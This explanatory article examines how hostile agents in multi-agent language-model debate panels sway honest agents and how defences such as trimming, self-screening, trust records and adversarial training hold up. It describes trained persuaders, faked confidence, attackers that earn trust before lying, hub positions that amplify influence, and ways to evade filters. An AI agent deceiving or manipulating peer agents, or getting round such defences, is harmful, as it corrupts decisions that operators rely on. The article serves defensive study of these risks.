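Earlier comparisons suggested adding a model from another family to a panel because it may make different mistakes, but the added model could also be hostile. Nilayam and colleagues tested both cases by replacing one of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with gpt-oss-120b, which was honest in one panel and instructed to defend a wrong answer in another. The panels worked on 262 hard mathematics problems, with four exchanges after the first answers. The figures are for the Llama agents only.

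| | Three Llama agents | Two, with an honest newcomer | Two, with a hostile newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debate | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Answers changed in the first exchange | 12% | 42% | 44% |
| Share of those changes that ended wrong | 89% | 35% | 90% |
| Accuracy after the first exchange | 42% | 70% | 34% |
| Final accuracy | 42% | 71% | 22% |

The honest newcomer raised its peers' final accuracy by 29 points, and the hostile one lowered it by 20. This doesn't prove that diversity caused the gain, because gpt-oss-120b may simply be better at math.

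The third row shows what Nilayam and colleagues call the harmful-revision rate, which is the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The rate is nearly the same in the all-Llama panel and the panel with a hostile newcomer. But agents in the second panel changed their answers almost four times as often, so changes that ended in a wrong answer made up 40% of all answers, compared with 11% in the all-Llama panel.

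With the hostile newcomer, accuracy fell by 9.5 points in the first exchange even though 4.4% of answers changed from wrong to right, so about 14% must have changed from right to wrong. The rest of the supposedly harmful changes, nearly two thirds of them (26% of all answers), went from one wrong answer to another.

### How likely may the newcomer be hostile?

The same results can answer a practical question. Suppose the newcomer is hostile with probability $q$. If it is honest, accuracy rises by a bonus $b$, and if it is hostile, accuracy falls by a penalty $d$. Adding it changes accuracy on average by

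$$(1-q)\,b - q\,d$$

This is positive as long as $q$ is below the break-even value

$$q^* = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

Nilayam and colleagues apply the formula to their harmful-revision rate. The honest newcomer lowers that rate by 53.9 points and the hostile one raises it by 0.9, so $q^* = 53.9/(53.9+0.9)$, or 98%. Taken literally, this result means an operator should add the newcomer even if it is almost certainly hostile. If the formula uses final accuracy instead, the bonus is 29 points and the penalty is 20, so $q^* = 29/(29+20)$, or 59%.

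The table repeats both calculations for the other panels. In the last row, the agents run on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and the newcomer is a small Gemma model.

| Panel | Break-even by harmful-revision rate | Break-even by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Small Llama, school word problems | 76% | 34% |

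Final accuracy is the better guide because an operator cares about right answers, not the share of changes that went badly. It doesn't always give the stricter limit. For GPT-4.1 the limit is higher because the hostile newcomer lowered final accuracy by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. For the small models, the newcomer must be honest about two times in three to be worth adding.

Even a limit of 59% is too high for most uses, because the formula treats losing a right answer as no worse than missing a correction. If losing a right answer matters three times as much, the limit for the Llama-3.1-70B panel falls to $29/(29+60)$, or 33%. A hostile agent may save its efforts for the questions that matter most, which an average over a test set would not show. The calculation also leaves out the newcomer's own vote, which adds to the gain if the newcomer is honest and to the loss if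 not.

### An honest outsider in a compromised panel

Nilayam and colleagues also asked what happens when the adversary is already there. They made one of three agents on the same model hostile, then replaced one of the two remaining honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b. To measure the damage they used a flip rate. Let $C_0$ be the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the start, and $C_F$ those among them that every honest agent still answered correctly at the end. Then

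$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|C_0| - |C_F|}{|C_0|}$$

If all the honest agents start out correct on 100 questions and are all still correct on 69 of them, the flip rate is 31%. Unlike the harmful-revision rate, it counts only correct answers that the panel started with and then lost.

| Panel | All honest | One hostile | One hostile, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
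| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, university science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In all three cases the outsider reduced the losses, and on mathematics they fell below those of the all-honest panel. But the outsider is one of the two honest agents in the last column, so if it seldom gives up a right answer, the flip rate falls even if the other honest agent gives up right answers as often as before. The earlier comparison, which excluded the outsider's own answers, shows that an honest outsider can help its peers, but that panel had no adversary.

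An adversary can also change individual agents' answers without changing the average. With GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the all-honest panel and the one with a hostile member ended with the same number of right answers. But in 78 cases an honest agent finished right only without the adversary, and in another 78 only with it. The adversary led some agents to a wrong answer and apparently kept others from abandoning a right one.

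The quality of the adversary's argument made no consistent difference in this panel. The flip rate stayed between 5% and 10% whether the adversary gave only a wrong answer, asserted it confidently or supplied reasons of varying length. This seems to contradict Ju and colleagues, whose persuader became far more effective with training. But the two studies used different honest agents, and the invented errors in the GPT-4.1 test were easy to check, so longer reasons may not have made them more convincing.

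### Stronger models and a different way to decide

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects in five-agent panels. After one exchange, a separate model, the orchestrator, read the agents' answers and evidence and made the decision. With GPT-4o in every role, one hostile agent that chose its own wrong answer overturned 7.5% of the answers the panel otherwise got right. When the researchers assigned the wrong answer, the agent overturned 14.8%. These are only about four and eight questions, so the difference means little.

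Across all the panels with hostile members, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But an adversary can also succeed by creating doubt. In one panel with three hostile agents, the two honest agents correctly named *Avatar* as the highest-grossing film. After reading three replies in favour of *Avengers: Endgame*, they called the evidence unclear, and the orchestrator sided with the three hostile agents.

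Liu and colleagues also tested different models on panels where three of the five agents were hostile and argued for the same wrong answer. In a plain vote, those three would win every time. With the orchestrator, the hostile agents overturned 28.3% of right answers on GPT-4o, 6.9% on GPT-5 and 3.3% on GPT-6 Astra.

Newer models may be better at weighing evidence. *Disagreements in Reasoning (2025)* reports, as Zhao and colleagues did, that models that reason before replying are harder to persuade. In *MADBench*, however, the hostile agents ran on the same model as the honest ones, so GPT-6 Astra may also have been less willing or able to argue for a falsehood. The hostile agents were only given instructions, not trained in persuasion, and nobody appears to have tested a trained persuader like the one from Ju and colleagues against a panel of leading late-2026 models.

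## How stubbornness, trust and position decide who prevails

In Ju and colleagues' meeting game, the adversary did the most harm when it could message every other agent. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues calculate how much an agent's position matters and how it combines with stubbornness and trust. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini compares the adversary to a neighbour who keeps insisting that you make noise at night. Whether the neighbour prevails depends on their persistence, their connections and how readily the others change their minds.

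### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim that no other model of opinion change has been through a sustained series of experiments on people. Applied to language-model agents, it treats an opinion as the probability an agent gives to an answer. After each round, agent $i$ has the opinion

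$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

The three parts pull in different directions:

- The first pulls the agent back to its starting view $s_i$. Its weight $\gamma_i$ is the agent's stubbornness.
- The second keeps the agent near its current opinion, however it got there. The self-weight $\alpha_i$ sets how slowly it moves.
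- The third moves the agent towards its peers' opinions. The trust weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and set how much each peer counts.

With stubbornness 0.2 and self-weight 0.5, an agent's initial opinion has a weight of 0.2, its current opinion 0.4, and its peers' average opinion 0.4. Suppose agent A in the party-venue debate started out 90% sure that the answer was 10, is now 70% sure, and has peers who are 20% sure on average. Its next opinion is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54, or 54% sure.

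### How well it fitted real exchanges

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round debates on 100 common-sense questions and 100 tasks that asked which software tool suits a request. One agent defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. In each round, every agent reported a probability for each of five options, and the researchers fitted the model's stubbornness, self-weight and trust values to these probabilities. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for. For the last two columns, they fitted the model to the debate through round seven and used it to predict the last three rounds.

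| Model | Common sense, all rounds | Tools, all rounds | Common sense, predicted | Tools, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 0.899 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.766 |

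These are high scores, but two features of the test helped the model. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well on the last three rounds. The most agreeable agents were also instructed to shift their beliefs 70–80% of the way towards those of a peer who gave any reason at all, which is close to telling them to average their beliefs with their peers'.

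### One agent that never moves

Take six agents who all read one another. The adversary has a stubbornness of 1 and is certain of a wrong answer. The five honest agents start out certain of the right one, have no stubbornness and a self-weight of 0.5, and trust each of their five peers equally, at 0.2. If $x$ is the probability that an honest agent gives to the wrong answer, then after the next round it is

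$$x' = 0.5x + 0.5\,(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8x) = 0.9x + 0.1$$

The distance between $x$ and 1 shrinks by a tenth every round. The honest agents pass 50% in the seventh round and 90% in the twenty-second, and $x$ stops changing only at 1. The adversary wins because nothing pulls the others back. Its arguments don't have to be good, and trusting it less only delays the result. Without an adversary, the same agents would settle on the average of their starting views.

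Now give the honest agents a stubbornness of 0.2. Their starting view puts a probability of 0 on the wrong answer, so the update becomes

$$x' = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.4x + 0.4\,(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8x) = 0.72x + 0.08$$

This stops at $x = 0.08/0.28$, or about 29%. The adversary still moves everyone, but the honest agents' starting views keep a fixed weight. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows more generally that if influence can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent has some stubbornness, each agent's opinion settles at a weighted average of the starting views.

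### The adversary's share in three positions

Once opinions have settled, an agent's current opinion and its next one are the same, so the update equation simplifies. With the values above, $b = 0.2s + 0.4b + 0.4 \times \text{peers}$, which gives $b = \tfrac13 s + \tfrac23 \times \text{peers}$. Abedini and colleagues call the weight on peers the effective peer pull:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.667$$

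The adversary's power is measured by its share of the final opinion, which is the weight of its starting view in the average of all $N$ agents' final opinions, including its own. For six agents with trust $w = 0.2$ in the adversary, this share depends on who hears whom.

**When the adversary is at the hub of a star**, the five honest agents hear only the adversary, so each ends up giving the adversary's view a weight of $\psi$. The adversary's share is (1 + 5 × 0.667)/6, or 72%. Trust has no effect, because the honest agents have nobody else to listen to.

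**When everyone hears everyone.** An honest agent's weight $x$ on the adversary's view comes partly from the adversary and partly from other honest agents it has already influenced:

$$x = \psi\,[w + (1-w)x] \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)} = \frac{0.133}{0.467} = 0.286$$

The share is (1 + 5 × 0.286)/6, or 40%.

When the adversary is at the edge of a star, it reaches the other four edge agents only through an honest hub. The hub's weight is $h = \psi[w + (1-w)y]$, and each of the other edge agents has weight $y = \psi h$. Solving these equations gives $h = 0.133/0.644 = 0.207$ and $y = 0.138$. The adversary's share is therefore (1 + 0.207 + 4 × 0.138)/6, or 29%.

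For a panel of any size, the three shares are

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}, \qquad r_{\text{all}} = \frac1N + \frac{(N-1)\,\psi w}{N\,[1-\psi(1-w)]}, \qquad r_{\text{edge}} = \frac1N + \frac{\psi w\,[1+(N-2)\psi]}{N\,[1-\psi^2(1-w)]}$$

In the fully connected panel, the adversary's share of the final opinion, $(1 + 5x)/6$, reaches half when $x = 0.4$. Putting 0.4 into the equation for $x$ gives a required trust of $w = 1/3$. At the edge of the star, the adversary would need a trust of 0.71 to reach half. At the hub, it already has more than half.

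However, votes don't shift in proportion to opinions. At a trust of one third, honest agents who started out certain of the right answer still give it 60%, so all five vote for it. Their votes change only when $x$ passes 0.5, which takes a trust above one half. Less trust is enough if the honest agents already gave the wrong answer some weight. At a trust of 0.2, those who started out giving the wrong answer 30% end at 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.3, or 50%.

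An adversary also sways the group faster from the hub, where it brings honest agents from 0 to 56% in two rounds, enough to change every vote. In the fully connected panel, honest agents reach only 14% in the same time. Keeping the debate short therefore gives some protection in a fully connected panel, but hardly any when the adversary is at the hub.

The positions ranked in the same order in the experiments. In panels of six, the adversary changed right answers to wrong ones 65% of the time from the hub, 33% in the fully connected panel and 24% from the edge, averaged over models, tasks and instructions. Some of these rates are close to the calculated shares, but that doesn't confirm the formulas, because the rates measure how often answers changed. The result matters mostly for systems in which a coordinator passes messages between agents, since that coordinator is a hub.

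An operator can also create a hub by accident. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the messages an agent could see from the ones that influence it. In their model, a source with standing $s$ gets influence in proportion to $s^{1/\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means narrow attention. If one source has a standing of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each, the first gets half the influence at $\beta = 1$ and 83% at $\beta = 0.3$. The researchers narrowed attention themselves by showing each agent only its top-ranked peers. On hidden-profile problems with 24 Qwen2.5-7B agents, widening the selection raised accuracy by 64 points when the most prominent agent was confidently wrong. That agent's effect was no weaker in larger groups. A central position can be useful if a good agent occupies it. Groups that had to coordinate had fewer conflicts when the stronger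 models were at the centre.

### What larger and firmer panels cost

The next table applies the formulas to panels of different sizes, with a peer pull of 0.667 and equal trust in every peer. The last column shows how many messages agents read per round if each agent hears all the others.

| Agents | Share at the hub | Share when all hear all | Share at the edge | Messages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
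| 4 | 75% | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| 6 | 72% | 40% | 29% | 30 |
| 8 | 71% | 32% | 22% | 56 |
| 20 | 68% | 14% | 9% | 380 |

Adding agents helps least when the adversary is at the hub, where it is most dangerous. The hub's share can never fall below the peer pull, however large the panel. In other positions, adding agents helps only if trust is spread more thinly as the panel grows. If an especially persuasive adversary keeps a fifth of everyone's attention, its share in a fully connected panel never drops below 29%. When Abedini and colleagues went from four agents to eight, the adversary generally succeeded less often, but the improvement was smallest when it was at the hub.

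Making agents more stubborn adds no running cost. Raising stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the peer pull to 0.333 and the adversary's share at the hub from 72% to 44%, but it also makes it harder for the honest agents to agree. In a fully connected panel, two honest agents with opposite starting views keep a third of their disagreement when stubbornness is 0.2 and two thirds when it is 0.5. An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong also gains influence, for the same reason an adversary does. Abedini and colleagues suggest making agents more stubborn through stricter instructions or reliance on a verified database. They also test a defence that lowers trust in agents with poor records.

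Some stubbornness may help a group even when no agent is hostile. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models slightly distort opinions when putting them into words. In groups without stubbornness, these distortions built up into a confident, wrong consensus. When agents were attached to their starting views, that attachment offset most of the distortions.

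Firmer agents didn't always resist better in the experiments. When a GPT-5 mini panel chose tools with the adversary at the hub, very agreeable agents gave up right answers 87% of the time and moderately agreeable ones 64%, as the model predicts. When everyone heard everyone, the order reversed, and the rates were 2% for very agreeable agents and 28% for moderately agreeable ones. (The article's caption calls this trait stubbornness, but the hub results make sense only if it means agreeableness.) GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. Perhaps the agreeable agents followed the majority, which was honest whenever they could hear it. Soffer and colleagues saw smaller models count votes in much this way, and a model that gives each peer a fixed weight can't represent that behavior.

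### What the model leaves out

Like the urn model of debate, the equation leaves out whether an argument is sound, which is a serious omission for questions with a right answer. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, which discussed either competition mathematics or political statements for eight rounds. On the mathematics, agents with the right answer influenced their peers most, and majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. El and colleagues replaced averaging with a model from the physics of magnets, in which an agent chooses between two sides at random but is more likely to choose the one with less social pressure against it. This model predicted the agents' answers to new questions better than the standard alternatives. The agents ran on small models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B,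 so right answers could well have more influence among better models.

Averaging also means that no agent can become surer of an answer than the surest agent was at the start, which isn't true of real debates. In the hiring example, every agent first prefers the weaker candidate, so under averaging, discussion can't make the stronger one win. Yet HiddenBench groups often solved such problems once the agents disclosed their facts.

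Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this limit with panels of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. The probability of the right diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of debates with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama debate it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. But the Llama panels ended on the right diagnosis only 43% of the time, less often than the other two, so these rises weren't part of a general move towards the truth.

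They also scored the Friedkin-Johnsen model more strictly, on how well it predicted changes in opinion from one round to the next instead of the opinions themselves. If an agent's opinion goes from 0.80 to 0.81, it is easy to predict the new value to within a few hundredths but much harder to predict the direction of the change. On this measure, R² was 0.30 to 0.37 for the debates used to fit the model and 0.04 to 0.12 for new ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Abedini and colleagues, who used other tasks and a persistent adversary, but they show how much of a high R² can come from opinions that barely change.

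Pokharel and Dantu explain the Llama results with a hidden anchor, a view the agent keeps returning to and that differs from its first answer. Adding the anchor raised R² on new debates to 0.44 for Llama but made predictions worse for gpt-oss-20b, whose behaviour stayed close to plain averaging.

Debates on contested topics also suggest that the language model itself pulls agents toward particular views. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism. They compared the results with the DeGroot model, which is the same averaging without stubbornness. The DeGroot model correctly predicted how fast the agents would converge in differently connected networks, but not where they would end up. It correctly classified the final view as for, neutral or against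 32% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Groups tended to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when the majority started on the other side.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this drift in groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as they discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. The fitted weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, and including it did not improve predictions of new discussions. Adding a term that pulls all the agents towards the same opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. By contrast, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that dialogues among five agents largely followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model, most closely with DeepSeek V3 and least closely with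 Mistral Large.

This conflict may arise partly because the papers define a starting view differently. Probine and colleagues assigned each agent an opinion that its model might not have given by default. Abedini and colleagues define the starting view more broadly, as whatever training and instructions have given the agent, so the same term in their equation could include the model's bias. The difference matters when all agents run on one model. If an adversary argues for an answer the model is already biased towards, the same bias in every honest agent helps the adversary, and the calculated shares will underestimate its influence.

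## Protecting the decision against a faulty or hostile agent

The persuader that Ju and colleagues trained cut the accuracy of honest agents from 69% to 25% through its messages alone. An operator who can't rule out such an agent in the group can filter what the other agents read, make them harder to persuade, or use a decision method that messages can't influence.

Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied the similar problem of how a network of machines can agree when some of them are broken or hostile. The term "Byzantine", for a member that may behave in any way, comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

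### What distributed computing guarantees

Suppose that $N$ members can all message one another, that messages arrive on time, and that every recipient knows who sent what. If $B$ of the members are Byzantine, an algorithm that always brings the honest ones to agreement exists exactly when

$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

Four members can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, seven can tolerate two, and three can't tolerate any. Suppose the three members are X, Y and Z. Y tells X the number 10, but Z reports that Y told it 8. X can't tell whether Y sent two different numbers or Z is lying, because X receives the same messages in both cases. A fourth member can break the tie by also reporting what Y told it.

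This guarantee doesn't extend to prompted agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) points out that the theorem proves only that a suitable algorithm exists. The honest members still have to carry it out exactly. A language-model agent writes a new reply each round, and nothing forces it to apply the same rule to the messages as its peers do, or the same rule it applied in the previous round.

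Even if the honest members agree, they may share a mistake, which *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) treats as a separate kind of fault. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that the classical limit on the number of faulty members, $B$, assumes that members fail independently. Under that limit, a panel of seven tolerates two faulty members, but if four of the seven run on the same model and it misreads the question, all four fail at once.

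### Agents that fail to agree on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents could agree in a game where no answer is better than another. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends all the others a number and a reason, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents end on the same number and one of them started with it.

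Groups often failed even when every agent was honest:

| Groups without a Byzantine agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 600 games | 41.6% |
| Four agents | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, no warning | 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. With up to three, the group still meets the classical condition of having more than three times as many members as faulty ones, since 11 is more than 3 × 3. Yet they report that a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result. This happened even though the attackers had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different members different things, which is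 how a faulty member defeats a group of three in the classical problem.

An operator can avoid timeouts by having a program count the answers after a fixed number of rounds, which produces a result whether or not the agents agree. The table also shows that warning agents about possible hostile members can hurt a group that has none. The warning alone lowered the Qwen3-14B groups' results by 16 points.

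### Dropping the extreme values

The best-known classical defence for agents that exchange numbers is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The operator chooses $F$, the largest number of hostile neighbours that an agent should withstand. In every round, each agent looks at its neighbours' numbers and drops the $F$ highest of those above its own and the $F$ lowest of those below, or all of them on a side that has fewer than $F$. It then averages the remaining numbers with its own.

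For example, if $F = 1$, an agent at 11 that hears 10, 12 and 90 drops 10 and 90 and moves to 11.5, the average of 11 and 12. A plain average of all four numbers would have moved it to 30.75.

The agent discards an honest agent's 10, but the rule guarantees that a hostile agent can move the others only within the range of numbers that honest agents named. Suppose the agent keeps a hostile agent's number that is higher than its own. Then it has dropped $F$ numbers at least as high. At most $F-1$ of those can be from hostile agents, so at least one honest agent named a number that high or higher. The same argument applies to numbers below the agent's own.

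Anand and Pappas applied a close variant of this filter to the number game, with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B. A program sorted the proposals, removed the highest and lowest, and showed each agent the rest. The agents still chose their own next number, so the mathematical guarantee did not strictly apply. The table gives the share of games in which all the honest agents ended on the same number when the filter removed six proposals from each end, which was more than the number of attackers.

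| Byzantine agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, but the differences are large, and the filter also reached nearly 100% in a longer series of 30 games per setting. An operator who knows only an upper limit on the number of attackers can still use the filter. However, the attackers were easy to filter out because they were told to push towards the top or bottom of the scale and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stays within the honest agents' range could evade it.

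Ju and colleagues tested trimming against their trained attacker in a similar game, with three honest agents instead of 15. Groups agreed 46% of the time without an attacker, 14% with one, and 23% with an attacker and trimming. Trimming helped much more against an attacker that named random numbers, raising the agreement rate from 30% to 66%. In a group this small, each honest agent hears three numbers and trimming discards two, leaving only one to coordinate with.

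This defence suits numbers because they have an order and a middle. If two agents answer 10 and 12, then 11.5 is a sensible compromise, and a third agent's answer of 90 is clearly far from both. Arguments and multiple-choice answers have no order or middle. For example, "the contract is void" isn't an extreme version of "the contract is valid", and the two can't be averaged.

For debates, Ju and colleagues therefore used support instead of distance to decide which message each agent ignores. Among the neighbours that disagree with it, an agent ignores the one whose answer has the fewest supporters. This protects the group when the majority is correct, but it can exclude a correct minority. In the party-venue problem, suppose A correctly says 10, B and C say 8 by mistake, and a hostile D also says 8. B and C will both ignore A's message, the only one that mentions the food charge.

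### Listening only to confident agents

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposes giving confident agents more influence. In its method, CP-WBFT, unsure agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. The paper reports strong results even when 85.7% of agents are faulty.

If agents report their own confidence, a hostile agent can claim to be certain. Suppose that A, B and C correctly answer 10 with confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, while the hostile agent D answers 8 and claims 1.0. If every agent reads only messages at least as confident as its own, A ignores B and C, which agree with it, and reads only D's wrong answer.

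Ju and colleagues made confidence harder to fake by having software calculate it from the probability that each agent's model gave to its chosen answer. Each agent saw only neighbours at least as confident as itself. This should expose an attacker assigned an answer to defend, because its model often gives that answer a low probability. The method doesn't help if the honest agents are unsure themselves, and it requires a provider that reveals token probabilities.

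### Having each agent screen its messages

An agent can also judge its peers' replies itself and ignore how confident they claim to be. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call their procedure Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each agent answers alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores theirs in the same way.
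3. Of the neighbours that score below its own answer, it drops up to $F$, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining replies with their scores and writes a revised answer, or keeps its old one.

The agents repeat the last three steps for $T$ rounds. For $n$ agents this takes $n(1+2T)$ model calls, because scoring and revising are separate calls. Seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds, compared with 49 for an ordinary debate of the same length and seven for an independent vote. Every agent needs more than $F$ neighbours, or the filter could leave it with nothing to read.

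The researchers compared this with CP-WBFT on panels of seven agents, where attackers sent a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1. The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, with all agents connected. Each panel had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker, except in the last row, where it had three attackers and four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

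| Questions | Strong agents' model | Confidence weighting | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

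Falsified confidence clearly does severe damage, even with strong models. The case for screening is weaker than it looks from the table, because both columns give results from debates. In the last row, all four GPT-5.6 agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. Screening prevented most of the damage from the debate, but the panel would have done better without debating at all.

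Lee and colleagues also note that the scoring can fail without an attacker, because an agent that is wrong and overconfident will give correct neighbours low scores and shut them out. The attackers in their study only repeated a weak model's mistakes and did not try to persuade. If a false argument is good enough to persuade an agent, that agent is likely to give it a high score.

### Adjusting trust to each agent's record

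Abedini and colleagues let the operator set the weights using questions with known answers. The software compares each agent's first answer, written before it reads any others, with the correct one. In the simplest version, the agents answer ten warm-up questions and each gets a trust weight equal to its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. Squaring widens the gap between good and poor agents. During the debate, every message shows its sender's weight, and the prompt includes an instruction to follow trusted agents over a simple majority.

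A second version skips the warm-up and starts all agents with a weight of 0.5. The operator then updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions in the main run. A combined version uses the warm-up and then the random checks. The table shows how often honest agents gave up a right answer, first with an attacker that is always wrong and then with one that answers the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust.

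| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust | Warm-up and checks, attacker earns trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Once an attacker has earned trust, freezing it is worse than having no defence, because the prompt then tells the honest agents to believe the attacker. Random checks repair most of the damage, although three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. An attacker could also escape the checks by lying only about the decision it is targeting, or by giving a correct first answer and then arguing for a wrong one, since only the first answer counts towards its record.

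Even when no attacker is present, the scheme requires about one in five of the questions the panel handles to have known answers. If the operator uses the records only to weight independent votes, an agent with a false reputation gets a heavier vote but doesn't sway the other votes.

### Training the honest agents to resist

All the defences so far leave the honest agents as easy to persuade as before, but Ju and colleagues also retrained them. They ran the persuader against honest agents on Qwen3.5-9B, saved what each agent had read before it replied, and had the model write several new replies to the same messages. They labelled a reply consistent if it gave the answer the same agent had given at that point in a debate without the persuader, and swayed if it gave a different answer. They then trained the model on 5,652 pairs of consistent and swayed replies to prefer the consistent ones.

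The training teaches an agent to answer as it would have in the same debate without the attacker, and it never supplies the right answer. If honest peers changed the agent's mind in the attacker-free debate, the changed answer counts as the consistent one, so the training doesn't simply reward stubbornness.

The next table shows the three honest agents' final accuracy under each defence on the 400 MMLU-Pro questions from the original attack.

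| Defence | No attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Dropping the least-supported answer (W-MSR) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Screening by each agent | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Confidence gate | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Trimming recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy, screening about a quarter and the confidence gate about a sixth. When no agent was hostile, none of them lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. In the number game, however, screening lowered the rate of agreement among honest agents from 46% to 25%, while the confidence gate raised it to 72%. Once the trained attacker joined, groups agreed about 14% of the time with or without either defense.

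Adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage. It also worked against the strongest persuader from earlier work, which was not used in training. Trained agents were 68.1% accurate against it, compared with 42.8% for agents without this training. The method requires access to the model's weights or to a service that can retrain it, and operators would probably have to repeat the training whenever they change models.

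These results probably overstate how well every defence in the table works, because the researchers did not retrain the attacker against any of them. In the trust experiment, GPT-5 mini's losses under a frozen warm-up rose from 2% to 83% once the attacker adapted to it. A persuader trained against the hardened agents might also find arguments that still work on them.

### Fixing the result before anyone speaks

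The surest way to stop messages from changing votes is to count the votes before the agents exchange any messages. A hostile agent can then affect the decision only through its own vote. In the earlier example, that one vote still lowered the accuracy of a panel of five by about 12 points.

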